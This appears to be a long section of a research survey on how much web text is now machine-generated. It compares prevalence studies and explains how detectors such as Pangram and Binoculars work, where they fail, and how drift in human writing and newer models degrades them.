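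The match is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure averages over everything published between late 2022 and July 2026, including the early months when models had written very little. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers what was new in mid-2025, after a rise from roughly zero. They also sampled differently, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month and accepting only one from each site. They took the earliest archived copy of each page and ran a commercial Pangram model on its longest paragraph, if it was in English and had at least 100 words.

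Sampling one page per site gives a rabbit breeder's site the same weight as a large newspaper. Obscure sites contain more synthetic text, so this should produce a higher figure than counting pages would. Dating pages by when an archive first saved them should lower the figure, because an old page can look new if it was first saved in 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) instead classifies entire sites by whether generated text dominates them.

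Dolezal and colleagues did not correct for detector error. In their own tests, the detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they used only 20 human and 20 synthetic texts for each length range. A test that small could easily miss an error rate of several percent. The near-zero synthetic share they found for the months before ChatGPT is better evidence that false positives were rare.

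On a standard sentiment test, the synthetic pages had an average positive score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the other pages. They were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1. A contaminated reference may therefore be more positive in tone and slightly more repetitive than a human one. However, the comparison does not control for subject matter, and a company's description of its own products will sound positive whoever writes it.

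The highest figure, 49.9 percent of articles in the first quarter of 2026, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the digital marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, and ran three commercial detectors on each. For two of the detectors, Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if most of it was classified as written by a model or with a model's help. For the third, it counted an article if the detector labelled it as a whole AI or mixed. The 49.9 percent is the average over the three detectors.

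Graphite's 49.9 percent is the highest result, even though Graphite generally counted an article only if most of its text was synthetic, while Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that a model had only edited. Correcting for detector error again makes little difference, changing the estimate by less than half a point. The three detectors flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed an average of about 1 percent of model-written test articles.

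Unlike the other samples, Graphite's contains only articles and lists, and only those with code that labels them as articles for search engines. Sites that depend on search traffic have the most reason to add that code, and also a strong reason to produce articles cheaply. Other kinds of article give very different results. An audit by Russell and colleagues (2026), cited by Visokay and colleagues, found detectable AI use in only about 9 percent of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025.

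| Study | What it counts | Date | Detector | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | The same | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Crawled English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
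| Bestvater and colleagues | Crawled English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | One newly archived English page per site | Mid-2025 | Commercial Pangram | About 35% |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% |

A developer who collects recent blog posts should expect contamination closer to Graphite's figure, while one who collects whole crawls with little filtering should expect it to be closer to the figures in the two studies of all pages. The synthetic share of words could be higher than these shares of pages, because longer pages are more often synthetic, or lower, because a page that a model only revised may contain mostly human words.

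### New articles level off while the crawl speeds up

The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. In Graphite's data, the synthetic share of new articles reached 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after two years. It then levelled off, at 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 percent a year later. Axios reported this under the headline *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Over nearly the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that the growth of synthetic text across all pages almost doubled in speed.

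One possible explanation is that the detectors miss text from newer models. If writers kept switching to such models, the true share could keep rising while the measured share stayed flat. For the true share to have risen from 50 to 60 percent while the measured share stayed at 50, the detectors' average sensitivity would have had to fall to about 82 percent.

Graphite's tests give no sign of such a fall. The agency had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, on the same topics as articles from before ChatGPT, and recorded how many each detector missed:

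| Detector | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| Copyleaks | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if Gemini had written every synthetic article and Graphite had used only Copyleaks, a measured share of 50 percent would mean a true share below 52 percent. The new models in this test therefore cannot alone have caused the plateau.

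The test was easy, however, because each model wrote its article from a 100-word summary and nobody edited the result. Graphite did not test model drafts that a person had reworked, and says that other models may be harder to detect. If publishers now edit drafts more heavily, the detectors could be missing a growing number of synthetic articles. Undetected text would not explain the acceleration, though, because it would also lower the count of all pages, so the true growth there would be even faster than the measured growth.

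Another possibility is that both trends are real, since a crawl contains pages of all ages. Even if the synthetic share of new pages stays level, the share of all pages will keep rising as new pages replace old ones. If a fraction r of pages is replaced each year, then roughly

yearly growth = r × (synthetic share of new pages − synthetic share of all pages)

Steady replacement of old pages explains why the synthetic share kept growing, but not why it grew faster. Suppose that Graphite's articles were typical of all new English pages. Between February 2023 and January 2025, an average of about 35 percent of new articles and about 9 percent of all English-only pages were synthetic, a difference of 26 points. From January 2025 to August 2026, the averages were about 50 and 24 percent, again a difference of 26 points. With steady replacement, the synthetic share should have grown at the same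 rate in both periods, but in Visokay and colleagues' estimates for English-only pages, its growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. Either sites began replacing their pages much faster, at about 41 percent a year instead of 26, or synthetic text kept spreading on pages other than new articles.

The second explanation seems more likely. Graphite suggests that the share of AI-written articles stopped growing because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results. That would give a marketing blog a reason to stop, but it matters less to a roofing contractor who wants a model to describe the firm's services or rewrite a ten-year-old page. Most of the growth was in the tiers where such businesses have their sites. None of the studies separates articles from other pages within one sample, so this explanation remains a guess.

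Pew's data support the acceleration. On .com domains, the share of pages that Bestvater and colleagues flagged rose from 1.6 percent in the first half of 2023 to 5.5 percent in the first half of 2025, or about 1.9 points a year. Over the next year it rose 3.9 points, to 9.4 percent. These are uncorrected counts, so the acceleration does not depend on Visokay and colleagues' statistical model. But both groups used the open Pangram detector, and if it has begun to flag more human-written pages, both would show an acceleration that did not happen.

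Common Crawl's coverage may also have changed. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably written by people, block the crawl. If more of them have blocked it since 2025, the synthetic share of the crawl would have risen even if people and models had kept publishing as before, and the crawl would overstate how synthetic the web is. A tool that takes its reference from Common Crawl would be just as contaminated, because it is trained only on the pages that remain.

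## Detectors trained on human writing from before 2022

All four groups that estimated the synthetic share of the web used some version of Pangram, a supervised detector from the New York company Pangram Labs. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) also used it to score whole books. A supervised detector learns from examples labelled human or synthetic. The human examples usually come from before 2022, because it is hard to be sure whether a person wrote a later text. These examples get older every year, while people's writing and the available models keep changing.

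### Learning from matched pairs

Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier to build an early version of their detector (*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, 2024). More than half were product and business reviews, 7 million were books, and only 23,000 were pieces of student writing.

For each human document they train on, Emi and Spero have a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a text of about the same length on the same topic. To mirror a review, they give the model the star rating, the name of the business and a word count. To mirror an essay, they ask the model for a title that suits the original, then for an essay with that title. Sometimes they also supply the original's opening sentences. Without this matching, the detector might learn only that models write on different topics or at different lengths.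 They also remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

Adding more random pairs stopped improving accuracy at around 40,000 examples per type of text, when it was about 98 percent. Emi and Spero then ran the half-trained detector over the remaining human documents and collected some of those it wrongly flagged. They had models write mirrors of these documents, added the documents and their mirrors to the training set, trained again, and repeated the cycle until the detector stopped improving. This procedure, called hard negative mining, cut the false-positive rate from 2.29 percent to 0.02 percent on human documents kept out of training.

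Pangram also adjusts the detector's scores after training to avoid false positives, according to its description of version 3.1, which generally lets more synthetic text through.

### Estimating a share from adjectives

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is synthetic without classifying each document. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share directly from word statistics. Ren and colleagues tested this method with an outdated reference.

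It needs one set of human texts and one set of synthetic texts. Liang and colleagues count how many sentences in each set contain a given adjective, which gives a probability h for human sentences and m for synthetic ones. To get the probability H(x) of a sentence x under human writing, they multiply together h for every adjective that the sentence contains and 1 − h for every adjective that it lacks. The same calculation with m gives M(x). They then choose the synthetic share e that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising

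L(e) = Σ log[(1 − e)H(x) + eM(x)]

where the sum runs over all sentences in the collection.

Estimating the synthetic share of a collection is simplest with a single adjective. Suppose that "meticulous" occurs in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of synthetic ones. If 2 percent of the sentences in a collection contain it, the estimated synthetic share is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 10 percent. But if people wrote the entire collection and now use the word in 1.5 percent of their sentences, the estimate is (1.5 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 5 percent, when the true share is zero.

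Liang and colleagues built the method to study peer reviews at AI conferences. Their human reference was reviews from one conference, ICLR, from 2018 to 2022. To test the method, they mixed later human reviews with synthetic ones in known proportions. The estimates fell within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR 2023 and within 2.4 points for a robotics conference. In reviews written after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that 10.6 percent of sentences were synthetic for ICLR 2024 and 16.9 percent for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing.

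The human reviews in these tests were at most about a year newer than the reference. Liang and colleagues list changes in topics and reviewers over time as a source of error. Other researchers have since applied the method to different material. For example, *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025) used it as the main measure of AI use in abstracts.

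### Accuracy on familiar text

Supervised detectors are very accurate on text that resembles their training data. Emi and Spero measured 99 percent accuracy on a benchmark of 1,976 documents covering ten types of text and eight language models. Their detector flagged none of 91 essays by learners of English as machine-written, though earlier detectors had often wrongly flagged this group. Pangram (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent and a miss rate of 0.34 percent for version 4, released in July 2026. When the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram on 495 human passages, it flagged none, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

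High accuracy can also come from how a test was built. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, notes that researchers tend to collect whatever human texts are available and then generate synthetic ones to go with them. In a collection of 1,882 Russian documents, Kirichenko found that a document's source alone was enough to separate human from synthetic text almost perfectly. A detector could score well on such a collection by recognising the source. Mirrors reduce this danger by matching topic and length, but they don't make the human texts any more recent. Emi and Spero checked that all the human texts in their benchmark were written before 2021, so its false-positive rate describes writing from that time.

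How well a detector identifies human writing depends heavily on the human examples used to train it. Ren and colleagues trained small detectors on one genre from a public benchmark and tested them on another. A detector trained on news classified only 10 percent of human recipes as human, and one trained on scientific abstracts classified 13 percent of human news as human. The training data contained far more synthetic examples than human ones, which made the detectors more likely to label text as synthetic. Even so, similar detectors trained on a mix of genres correctly classified 75 percent of the human texts in that mix.

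### If language models had spread after 2010

It is hard to measure how well a detector handles human writing from 2026, because few recent texts are known to have been written by a person. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem with the simulation described earlier, in which they pretended that language models had spread just after 2010. This let them test detectors on abstracts from as late as 2020, which people had certainly written.

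The abstracts came from the preprint server arXiv, with 10,000 from every second year. Four recent language models wrote the synthetic mirrors. Ren and colleagues built their supervised detector by training DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to classify single sentences. They trained it on 2,500 human and 2,500 synthetic abstracts from the 2010 set, and repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the data.

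The detector correctly identified 85.9 percent of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4 percent of those from 2020, so its false-positive rate rose from 14.1 to 26.6 percent. Its scores for synthetic sentences hardly changed, so almost all the added errors were human sentences labelled synthetic. The estimator of Liang and colleagues erred in the same direction, producing the false rise from 2.3 to 15.1 percent described earlier.

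The usual correction for detector error would not have fixed this. Suppose a researcher in 2020 had measured a false-positive rate of 14.1 percent on control texts from 2010, and the detector's sensitivity was 90 percent. With 26.6 percent of sentences flagged, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give an estimated prevalence of (26.6 − 14.1)/(90 − 14.1), or about 16 percent, in a collection with no synthetic text. Visokay and colleagues face the same risk with their control crawls.

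The simulation probably exaggerates the problem for the best detectors. Single sentences are harder to classify than whole documents, and 5,000 abstracts are a tiny training set compared with Pangram's. The mix of disciplines on the server may also have changed over the decade, so part of the drift may reflect new subjects rather than a new style. The cause makes little difference to a writer whose work gets flagged, but the drift could be slower in a field with stable topics.

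Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to real ones from 2023 and 2025. Their supervised detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as a method designed to cope with drift did. Pangram's estimate was close to the drift-resistant one. Nobody knows the true share, but the agreement suggests that a large and varied training set can keep a detector reliable through about five years of change.

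### What editing does to a human manuscript

A study from August 2026 isolates the effect of style by keeping the author and the content the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers from a professional editing service, each in its original form and as a human editor had revised it. They ran 13 public detectors on both versions. Three of these were supervised classifiers, with the following shares of documents flagged:

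| Detector | 2018–2022, original | 2018–2022, edited | 2023–2025, original | 2023–2025, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

The very high rates are partly due to the threshold, because Park and colleagues flagged every document that scored at least 0.5 instead of adjusting the cut-off for each detector. They also tested no commercial products. The comparison between versions is more informative. Editing made RoBERTa slightly more likely to flag a document and MAGE much less likely to, and the effect on MAGE grew with the amount of editing. The effect of more polished human writing on false positives therefore depends on what each detector has learned, and it will not always be the increase that the simulation might suggest.

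The later columns are harder to interpret. MAGE flagged 10.1 percent of the unedited manuscripts from 2023 to 2025, close to its rate for edited ones in the earlier period. Park and colleagues suggest that highly polished writing has become more common. But the service restricts only its editors' use of AI, and customers may have had a model polish their drafts before submitting them. If so, some of the flags that Park and colleagues count as false positives after 2022 are correct. Any test of a detector on recent writing of uncertain origin has the same problem.

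### GPT-5.4 and the May update

The synthetic examples also go out of date, because each new language model writes a little differently. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55 percent of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, another open model. When training and test text came from the same model, detectors nearly always caught more than 89 percent. They also transferred better between models with similar output, such as different versions of Gemini.

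Emi and Spero found that Pangram caught at least 99.6 percent of text from seven open models missing from its training data. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Emi reported in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* (2025) that Pangram could reliably detect its text without having trained on it, and that the company had not yet seen the detector fail on any language model.

GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, six days after the date on *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai 2026). Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and several older models rewrite the same 100 human abstracts from 2010, without trying to avoid detection. Pangram 3.2 detected nearly all of the older models' rewrites and flagged none of the human originals, but it labelled only 34 percent of the GPT-5.4 abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. With a sample of 100 abstracts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 25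 to 43 percent.

Pangram's own test had a very different result. *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026), published the day after the model's release, reported a detection rate of 99.5 percent on essays and letters that GPT-5.4 had written from the company's prompts. Ren and colleagues note this figure and can't say for certain why their results differ, but they suggest that text length may have played a part, or that their prompt and abstracts were unlike Pangram's training data.

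Neither explanation alone accounts for the failure, since Pangram reliably detected abstracts that older models wrote from the same prompt. The combination of a new model and an unfamiliar task seems to have caused it. Both figures could then be correct, because a teacher checking essays might get something like the first result while a journal checking abstracts might get something like the second.

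The company's next update suggests that the weakness was real. Pangram listed better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among the main changes in version 3.3, and claimed a threefold improvement for GPT-5.5 Pro. If this means that version 3.3 catches three times as many texts, version 3.2 caught at most a third of them, but it could also mean that version 3.3 misses a third as many. When Ren and colleagues repeated their test with version 3.3.2 in May 2026, it detected a much larger share of the GPT-5.4 abstracts. Pangram says 3.3.2 is the same underlying model as 3.3 with bug fixes, so the gain probably came from the new training in 3.3.

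### Why human drift is harder to repair

Pangram could recover within about two months because anyone with access to a new model can produce as many labelled examples as they can afford. The developer has the model write mirrors of old human documents, adds them to the training set and retrains the detector. A developer can also discover the failure easily by generating text on the day the model is released and counting how much of it the detector misses.

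A developer who wants examples of human writing from 2026 has to pay for verified texts or accept ones that a model may have written. If the detector flags a recent document of unknown origin, nobody can tell whether it has made a mistake, so a rising false-positive rate can go unnoticed. In one simulation, changes in human writing led to false accusations, whereas a new model mainly causes detectors to miss synthetic text.

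Adding unverified recent text to the human examples could make the detector worse, because it would learn to classify some synthetic text as human. Charoenphakdee and colleagues analysed this kind of contaminated training.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

Ren and colleagues propose to keep updating the detector with the unlabelled texts that people submit to it, a form of test-time adaptation. Their main version needs labelled examples of only one class, plus a batch of unlabelled text that mixes both classes.

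Suppose a batch contains 600 human texts and 400 from a new model, and the developer has a good collection of older human writing. The developer looks for the classifier that labels the fewest texts in the batch as human while still labeling the older writing as human. The 600 human texts resemble the older writing, so they keep their label. The count therefore can't fall below 600, and it reaches 600 only if the classifier labels all 400 new texts as synthetic. The developer doesn't need to identify those 400 in advance. In practice, the algorithm alternates between estimating how much of the batch is human and retraining the classifier with the rest as examples of synthetic text.

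For drift in human writing, the roles are reversed. The developer generates labelled synthetic text and looks for the classifier that recognises all of it while flagging as little of the batch as possible. A third version adds the old human examples back in. The table shows the share of human sentences that each detector recognised in the simulation:

| Detector | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with examples from 2010 | 85.9% | 73.4% |
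| Adapted, with labelled synthetic text only | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Adapted, with labelled synthetic text and human text from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% |

Adaptation also helped detectors catch text from new models. On the public benchmark, a detector trained on text from a Llama chat model caught 41 percent of text from MPT, another open model, while an adapted detector caught 97 percent. The adapted detector also held up much better when people reworded synthetic text to avoid detection.

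These results depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. Half of the unlabelled text in the drift experiment was synthetic, and the method works only if the batch contains enough synthetic text of a similar kind. The version that resisted drift best was worse than the supervised detectors at catching synthetic text. Ren and colleagues didn't test what happens when human and model writing change together, or how the method handles documents that a person and a model wrote jointly. They also warn that someone could submit misleading texts to corrupt the detector.

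Changing the detector with every batch could also be unfair, because the same essay could pass one week and fail the next depending on what other people submitted. Verdicts would then be hard to explain or appeal. This matters less for prevalence estimates, where researchers judge a whole collection at once.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Adaptation also assumes that some classifier can tell human and synthetic text apart. How well any classifier can do so depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions, which limits balanced accuracy to (1 + TV)/2. The limit follows from writing balanced accuracy as

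1/2 + (sensitivity − false-positive rate)/2

A detector's sensitivity is the probability that it flags model writing, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags human writing. Because both are probabilities of the same event, they can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, whatever the detector's method or amount of training data. If human and model writing became identical, that distance would be 0 and the best detector would do no better than a coin toss.

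The distributions of human and synthetic text are still far apart for text like that in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Pangram had a balanced accuracy of 98 percent on abstracts by gpt-oss-120b, which requires a distance of at least 0.96. But the distance seriously limits detection well before the distributions meet. At a distance of 0.4, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent could catch at most 41 percent of synthetic texts. If one document in a hundred were synthetic, about seven in ten of the texts it flagged would be human-written.

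It is an open question whether the distributions of human and LLM-generated text will converge. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, expect the gap to narrow but not close as models improve and people pick up the models' habits. They also note that "LLM-generated text" has no agreed definition, and that detectors mostly learn from the output of simple, direct prompts. The gap may therefore be smaller for text that a person has guided or edited. Kirichenko, however, cites a study by Reinhart and colleagues (2025) which found that grammatical and rhetorical differences from human writing persist as models grow.

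Estimates of how much of a collection is synthetic could remain useful for longer than verdicts on single documents, because small differences add up over a large collection. But they would need an increasingly accurate human reference. If "meticulous" occurred in 1 percent of human sentences and 1.2 percent of synthetic ones, it would occur in 1.02 percent of sentences in a collection that was 10 percent synthetic. A collection with no synthetic text would show the same rate if people's own use of the word had risen from 1 to 1.02 percent.

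## Perplexity as a detector and as a filter

Supervised detectors need labelled human examples, which go out of date. A developer can avoid collecting them by using an existing language model to compute each text's perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) presents Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that treats unusually predictable text as synthetic. But *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux et al., 2019) describes a web filter that treats predictable pages as the best ones. If model output is more predictable than human writing, a developer who builds a training corpus with such a filter will tend to keep the text that a detector would flag as synthetic.

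### The Binoculars score

Language models usually choose likely words, so their output tends to have low perplexity. But a prompt that the detector doesn't receive can lead to output with high perplexity. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request made the word "capybara" likely, but a detector receives only the answer, where "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair. The answer's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text.

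Binoculars corrects for this by comparing a text's perplexity with the value one would expect for a machine writing in the same context. It uses two related models: Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version with further training in following instructions. The score is

B = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator is the average of −log p over the words in the text, where p is the probability Falcon-7B-Instruct gives each word. The denominator averages this same −log p over the possible words at each position, weighted by the probability Falcon-7B gives them.

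Suppose a text has reached "The sky is" and only three words can follow. These probabilities are invented:

| Next word | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct | −log p under Falcon-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| grey | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| falling | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The expected value is 0.50 × 0.22 + 0.30 × 1.90 + 0.20 × 3.00, or 1.28. The next word adds 0.22 to the numerator's total if it is "blue" and 3.00 if it is "falling", and either word adds 1.28 to the denominator's. Over many such choices, a writer who followed Falcon-7B's probabilities would score 1, and one who followed Falcon-7B-Instruct's would score 0.48.

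Real scores are closer together. Human writing averages about 1, and Hans and colleagues flag anything below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, because its words were unsurprising for a passage on such an odd subject. Random strings of word fragments scored about 1.35.

Hans and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.901 because it gave the highest accuracy on six collections of news, stories, student essays and biomedical text, half human and half synthetic. In tests, the detector caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. Its results for other models were already uneven in March 2024, when it missed 3 percent of 129 texts from Google's Gemini Pro and 58 percent of 129 from GPT-4, although it had caught about 90 percent of the GPT-4 texts in an existing collection.

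### Why famous texts look synthetic

Hans and colleagues also scored 11 well-known human texts, three of which fell below the threshold. The table shows some of them, with the capybara text for comparison:

| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara text by GPT-4 | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 | Synthetic |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Synthetic |
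| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Synthetic |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| Passage from Harry Potter | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | Human |
| An unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

A model that has trained on many copies of a text can predict each next word almost exactly. It gives the actual words higher probabilities than the alternatives Falcon-7B would sometimes have produced, so the numerator falls further than the denominator. The Bible can trigger the detector for the same reason. One of the few false positives in the tests of *DeGenTWeb*, which uses Binoculars to classify whole websites, was a site that hosts the Bible.

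Dividing by cross-perplexity reduces the problem without removing it. The two Dylan songs have very different perplexities, presumably because only the famous one was widely copied, yet the detector classifies both as human-written.

Hans and colleagues think flagging the Constitution is consistent with the tool's purpose, because a language model could easily have produced that text. They note that this may suit someone looking for plagiarism but not someone removing synthetic text from a training corpus. The corpus builder would lose some of the most quoted human writing. A list of exceptions could protect the famous works, but stock phrases also cause false flags. Another of DeGenTWeb's false positives was a shopping site whose pages still contained footer disclaimers.

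### Fifteen pages per site

*DeGenTWeb* looks for sites where a model wrote most or all of the informative prose, with little human input. It combines the scores of 15 pages from each site because false positives and false negatives on single pages are too common for a survey of the web.

The system first extracts each page's main text. It drops pages that are not in English or have fewer than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), then applies rules that reject lists, fragments and repetitive text. It also drops pages that share more than half their text with other pages on the site. Binoculars scores the remaining pages. The system summarises a site's 15 scores by every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th, and a simple classifier uses those nine numbers to label the site.

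To train and test the classifier, the developers needed sites of known origin. For human sites they took 10,000 from Common Crawl's October 2014 archive. For synthetic ones they had eight language models replace the main text on every sampled page of 1,172 old sites. The model first wrote a short description of the page, then produced a new text from that description alone. The error rates fell as the developers added each filter:

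| Pages that the system scores | Human sites flagged | Synthetic sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Only those with at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Only those that also pass the prose rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Only those that are also mostly unique within the site | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The developers repeated the test on 30 random divisions of the data, and the system did at least as well as these figures in nine out of ten. With one page per site instead of 15, the system flagged 0.70 percent of human sites and missed 15.2 percent of synthetic ones.

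Using more pages averages out random errors, but not errors that every page on a site shares. All the pages of a Bible site are memorised text, for example, so a larger sample only makes the wrong verdict more certain. The false-positive rate of 0.12 percent is also based on human writing from 2014. Ren and colleagues' simulation showed that a supervised detector can become less reliable on human text within a decade, and nobody has checked DeGenTWeb on recent sites that are known to be human.

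### Which sites are mostly synthetic

The developers applied the system to 117,069 sites that Common Crawl archived between January 2020 and July 2026, and classified 7.3 percent as mostly synthetic. They then dated each site by its earliest sampled page. The mostly synthetic share was 2.0 percent for sites from the second half of 2022, 25.0 percent for the first half of 2025 and 20.9 percent for January to July 2026.

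These figures apply only to sites with plenty of English prose, and just 9 percent of the sites the developers sampled had 15 suitable pages. The figures also leave out most sites where a model only polished human text. When the developers built 328 such sites as a test, the system flagged no more than three in any trial. The 20.9 percent is therefore not comparable with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent of pages, which includes edited text.

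An old web address doesn't guarantee human writing. The developers also collected sites from Bing search results in 2025, and 68 percent of the mostly synthetic ones had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had changed hands. HackySackGame.com showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later published advice on injuries. Other sites kept their subject but switched to model output. On one car-maintenance site, every guide from after ChatGPT's release began with the kind of code marker that chatbots put around web-page code, a clue that doesn't depend on any detector.

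One publisher can also contaminate a reference on a large scale. The developers found 18 mostly synthetic sites that sent their advertising income to the same account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author. Together they had over 290,000 posts.

### Newer models escape detection

In April 2025 the developers made 45 test sites with an AI tool from the website company Wix, and the system missed about 2 percent of them. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the developers made 67 more sites, and the system flagged none of them. The median page score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, close to the human average.

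Wix does not reveal which models it uses, so the developers also built seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026:

| Model that wrote the sites | Share that the system missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% to 29% |

The intermediate figures are rough because there are only seven sites per model. But a recent release date alone doesn't prevent detection, since Binoculars caught most of the sites written by the models in the last row.

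One possible reason comes from Hans and colleagues, who suspect that one pair of models can detect the output of many others because language models share nearly the same architecture and learned from Common Crawl pages of similar dates. The Falcon models date from 2023, and newer models may resemble them less. In that case, Binoculars' standard for machine text has gone out of date, rather than its standard for human writing.

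Replacing the Falcon pair may not be a simple remedy. Visokay and colleagues tried Binoculars with Qwen2.5-7B models and dropped that version, partly because it separated human from synthetic English poorly. It scored 0.702 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The commercial Pangram detector correctly classified all 660 blog posts that DeGenTWeb sampled from the new Wix sites, and all 660 pages from 2014. Any single Binoculars threshold would have misclassified at least 37.5 percent of these pages. But classifying 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars on a rented processor. DeGenTWeb kept Binoculars and describes its prevalence figures as lower bounds.

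### The dip in late 2025

The measured share of mostly synthetic sites rose after ChatGPT's launch, then fell in the second half of 2025. The developers speculate that site owners had moved to newer models whose text Binoculars misses. If the true share had stayed at its early-2025 level, Binoculars would have had to miss only about one synthetic site in six to produce the 2026 figure of 20.9 percent. If it missed half of them, the true share would be around 42 percent.

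The other evidence also points to an artefact. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for all pages rose faster after January 2025 than before, and Graphite's estimate of the share of synthetic articles stayed level. Chance is unlikely to explain the low 2026 figure, because the sample of 2,839 sites from that period has a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points. But the mix of sites could have changed.

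The tests on new models don't prove the developers' explanation, because all nine models came out in 2026, after the dip had begun. At least one model available in late 2025 was easy to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, was one of the eight models used to write the synthetic test sites, and the system missed 1.5 percent of those sites in total. Even if Haiku had written every missed site, the system would have missed only about 12 percent of Haiku's sites. GPT-5, released in August 2025, might account for the dip, but the developers did not test it.

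### Close to chance on ordinary pages

Visokay and colleagues rated Binoculars much lower, using the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Using a statistical model, they estimated that Binoculars scores between −0.06 and 0.04 on web pages, depending on the kind of page. The detector flagged about 3 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, so an index of 0.04 would mean it catches only about 7 percent of synthetic pages. It had caught 72.7 percent of synthetic texts on RAID, a benchmark of texts from many language models.

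Visokay and colleagues used a model to infer the web figure from the benchmark results and the pattern of flags by Binoculars and Pangram across the crawls. If the model's assumptions are wrong, the index could be wrong too.

DeGenTWeb's data suggest that Binoculars detects a change in the text of real websites after ChatGPT's release. DeGenTWeb examined 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before the release and four from after. On 14 percent of these sites, scores clearly fell, meaning that the 75th percentile of the later pages' scores was below the 25th percentile of the earlier pages' scores. With the dates shuffled at random, only about 1 percent of sites met this test. The comparison needs no score threshold or labelled examples. It can't show that models caused every fall, since a site's human writers may have changed their style or subject.

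Differences in the pages each group scored help reconcile the two results. Visokay and colleagues kept pages with as few as 500 characters. Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of human pages with 500 to 900 characters, compared with 1.3 percent of those with at least 1,800. The group also counted pages that a model had only edited, and Binoculars is weak on mixed authorship. It detected 34 percent of texts that people had written with a model, while the open Pangram detector detected 94 percent. Binoculars may therefore be nearly useless for judging a random page but still work on 15 long pages from one site, if an older model wrote them.

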